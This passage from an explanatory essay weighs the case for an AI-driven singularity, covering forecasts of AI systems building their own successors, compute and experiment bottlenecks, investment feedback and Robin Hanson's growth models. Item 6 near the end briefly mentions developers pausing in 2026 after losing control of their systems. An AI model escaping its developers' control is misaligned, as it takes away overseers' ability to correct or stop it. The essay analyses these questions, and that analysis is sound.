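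Forecasters in a METR study from August 2025 were fairly doubtful that growth in effective computing (computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because AI systems could build their successors without human help even if each generation improved on the last by a smaller amount.

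*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which the outcome depends on how strong the feedback is, how quickly further improvement gets harder, and how long a better system takes to make research more productive. If testing and releasing each new model takes six months, even strong feedback will take years to become obvious.

### Scarce computing and slow experiments

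AI researchers need computers to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs and that the rest went into experiments. A million automated researchers would have plenty of ideas, but they would have to wait for computing power to test them.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. If progress depends equally on the two and their elasticity of substitution is 0.5, unlimited thinking can at most double the rate of progress. This applies the task model of the economy to a laboratory. If the elasticity is above one, more thinking can make up for the missing experiments. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from companies' spending, but got opposite answers depending on whether they allowed for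 the growing size of frontier experiments.

Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, where C is capability, A algorithmic efficiency and T the computing available for training:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until someone builds a larger data centre. Real algorithms are probably not this limited, but research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that much past progress in algorithms was useful mainly at large scale.

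Some parts of AI development also have little room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as efficient. A company might therefore see a year or two of very rapid progress while AI agents work through the problems that are easy to check, and then return to the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also expect an acceleration to come first in fields such as software and mathematics, which would be a version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle.

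More investment could relieve the shortage of computing. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips to make AI better still. In the model, the strength of this loop is added to that of the software loop. If software feedback is 0.56, investment must add 0.44 for the whole process to accelerate. Investment works more slowly because companies have to build power stations and chip factories, and people can object to them. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

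### Hanson's economic route

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that technology determines which investments are available, while human nature determines how much people will invest. People prefer to have things sooner, so they discount the future by about 3% a year. They also have less reason to save if they expect to be richer later. Investors therefore want a return of about 5% when consumption per person grows by 2% a year, and would want about 23% if it grew by 20%.

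In his model, with ordinary attitudes to risk,

total growth = s × (p − n) / (i − s)

Here s is the share of all capital that people use to make more capital, p is the discount rate, n is population growth and i is the share of an investment's total return that goes to the investor. i is usually less than 1 because others copy the idea and get part of the benefit. Hanson set i to 0.5, p to 3% and n to 1.4%.

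| Share of capital used to make more capital (s) | Total growth per year | Return needed on the worst investment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (Hanson's figure for 1995) | 3.4% | 10% |
| 0.45 | 14% | 32% |
| 0.49 | 78% | 160% |

Explosive growth is thus possible in the model, but only if even the worst investment anyone makes is extremely profitable. A technology that improves only a few industries is not enough. Investors race to be first into any unusually good project and start so early that most of the extra profit disappears, while people elsewhere keep building shops and roads at ordinary returns. Hanson extrapolated the rise in saving since the eighteenth century and thought the economy might reach its fast mode around 2150.

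Human impatience is a weaker limit than it first appears, because people would save more if a technology offered high enough returns. Hanson also assumed that investors keep roughly the preferences that evolution gave them, but a company run by machines might wait much longer for returns.

Hanson's "Economics of the Singularity" (2008) divides human history into periods of roughly steady growth. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years or so in the industrial era. Farming made growth almost 280 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. A similar speedup today would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

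Two past changes are far too few to predict a third, and the figures for early periods are rough guesses. But the pattern does show that growth can change suddenly after a long steady period. Someone in 1700 who extended the trend of the previous thousand years would have badly underestimated later growth.

Hanson thought the most likely cause of a new break was machines that could replace human workers. Such machines would fit his 1998 condition better than any earlier technology, because nearly every investment needs labour. A machine that could do any job would raise the return on shops and roads as well as on software. But it would also have to do physical jobs, which AI systems still do badly.

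### What a repaired argument owes

An argument for a singularity built from these parts would be stronger than Kurzweil's, but it would still have to answer the objections from economics and human nature. Its defenders would need to supply six things:

1. A named measure of output. They should say in advance whether they expect a jump in research on AI, in the economy, or in both, and how large it will be. Economic growth of 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold, would do for the economy. For AI research, a suitable measure would be the time taken to double algorithmic efficiency with computing held fixed.

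2. Evidence on substitution. Inside laboratories, companies could give teams different amounts of computing and labour at random and compare their progress. A cheaper method that Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice both. For the wider economy, defenders would have to show that the tasks AI cannot do are shrinking as a share of spending.

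3. A source of funding. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still pay for most of their spending. Either customers have to take over that cost, or someone else must have a reason to keep paying after copies of last year's system have become almost free.

4. Competence in physical tasks. Robots would have to build data centres, power stations and chip factories with little human help. The alternative is to show that software could improve enormously on existing computers, which requires the feedback to stay above one for many doublings.

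5. Separation of AI progress from merger. Evidence that machines are becoming more intelligent says nothing about whether people can join them. Chalmers expects brain enhancement to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because a biological core would limit both speed and design. Anyone who predicts Kurzweil's Singularity needs separate evidence that brain links will improve fast enough and that healthy people will want them.

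6. An account of why people would not stop it. Rivalry between countries is the usual answer, and the view Chalmers heard at West Point is a fair summary of it. But the United States and China have both signed arms control treaties with rivals, and the companies' pauses in 2026 show that developers will sometimes stop when they lose control of their systems. Defenders would have to explain why governments would fail to agree on limits even after a serious accident, or why a limit that lasted only a few years would make no difference.
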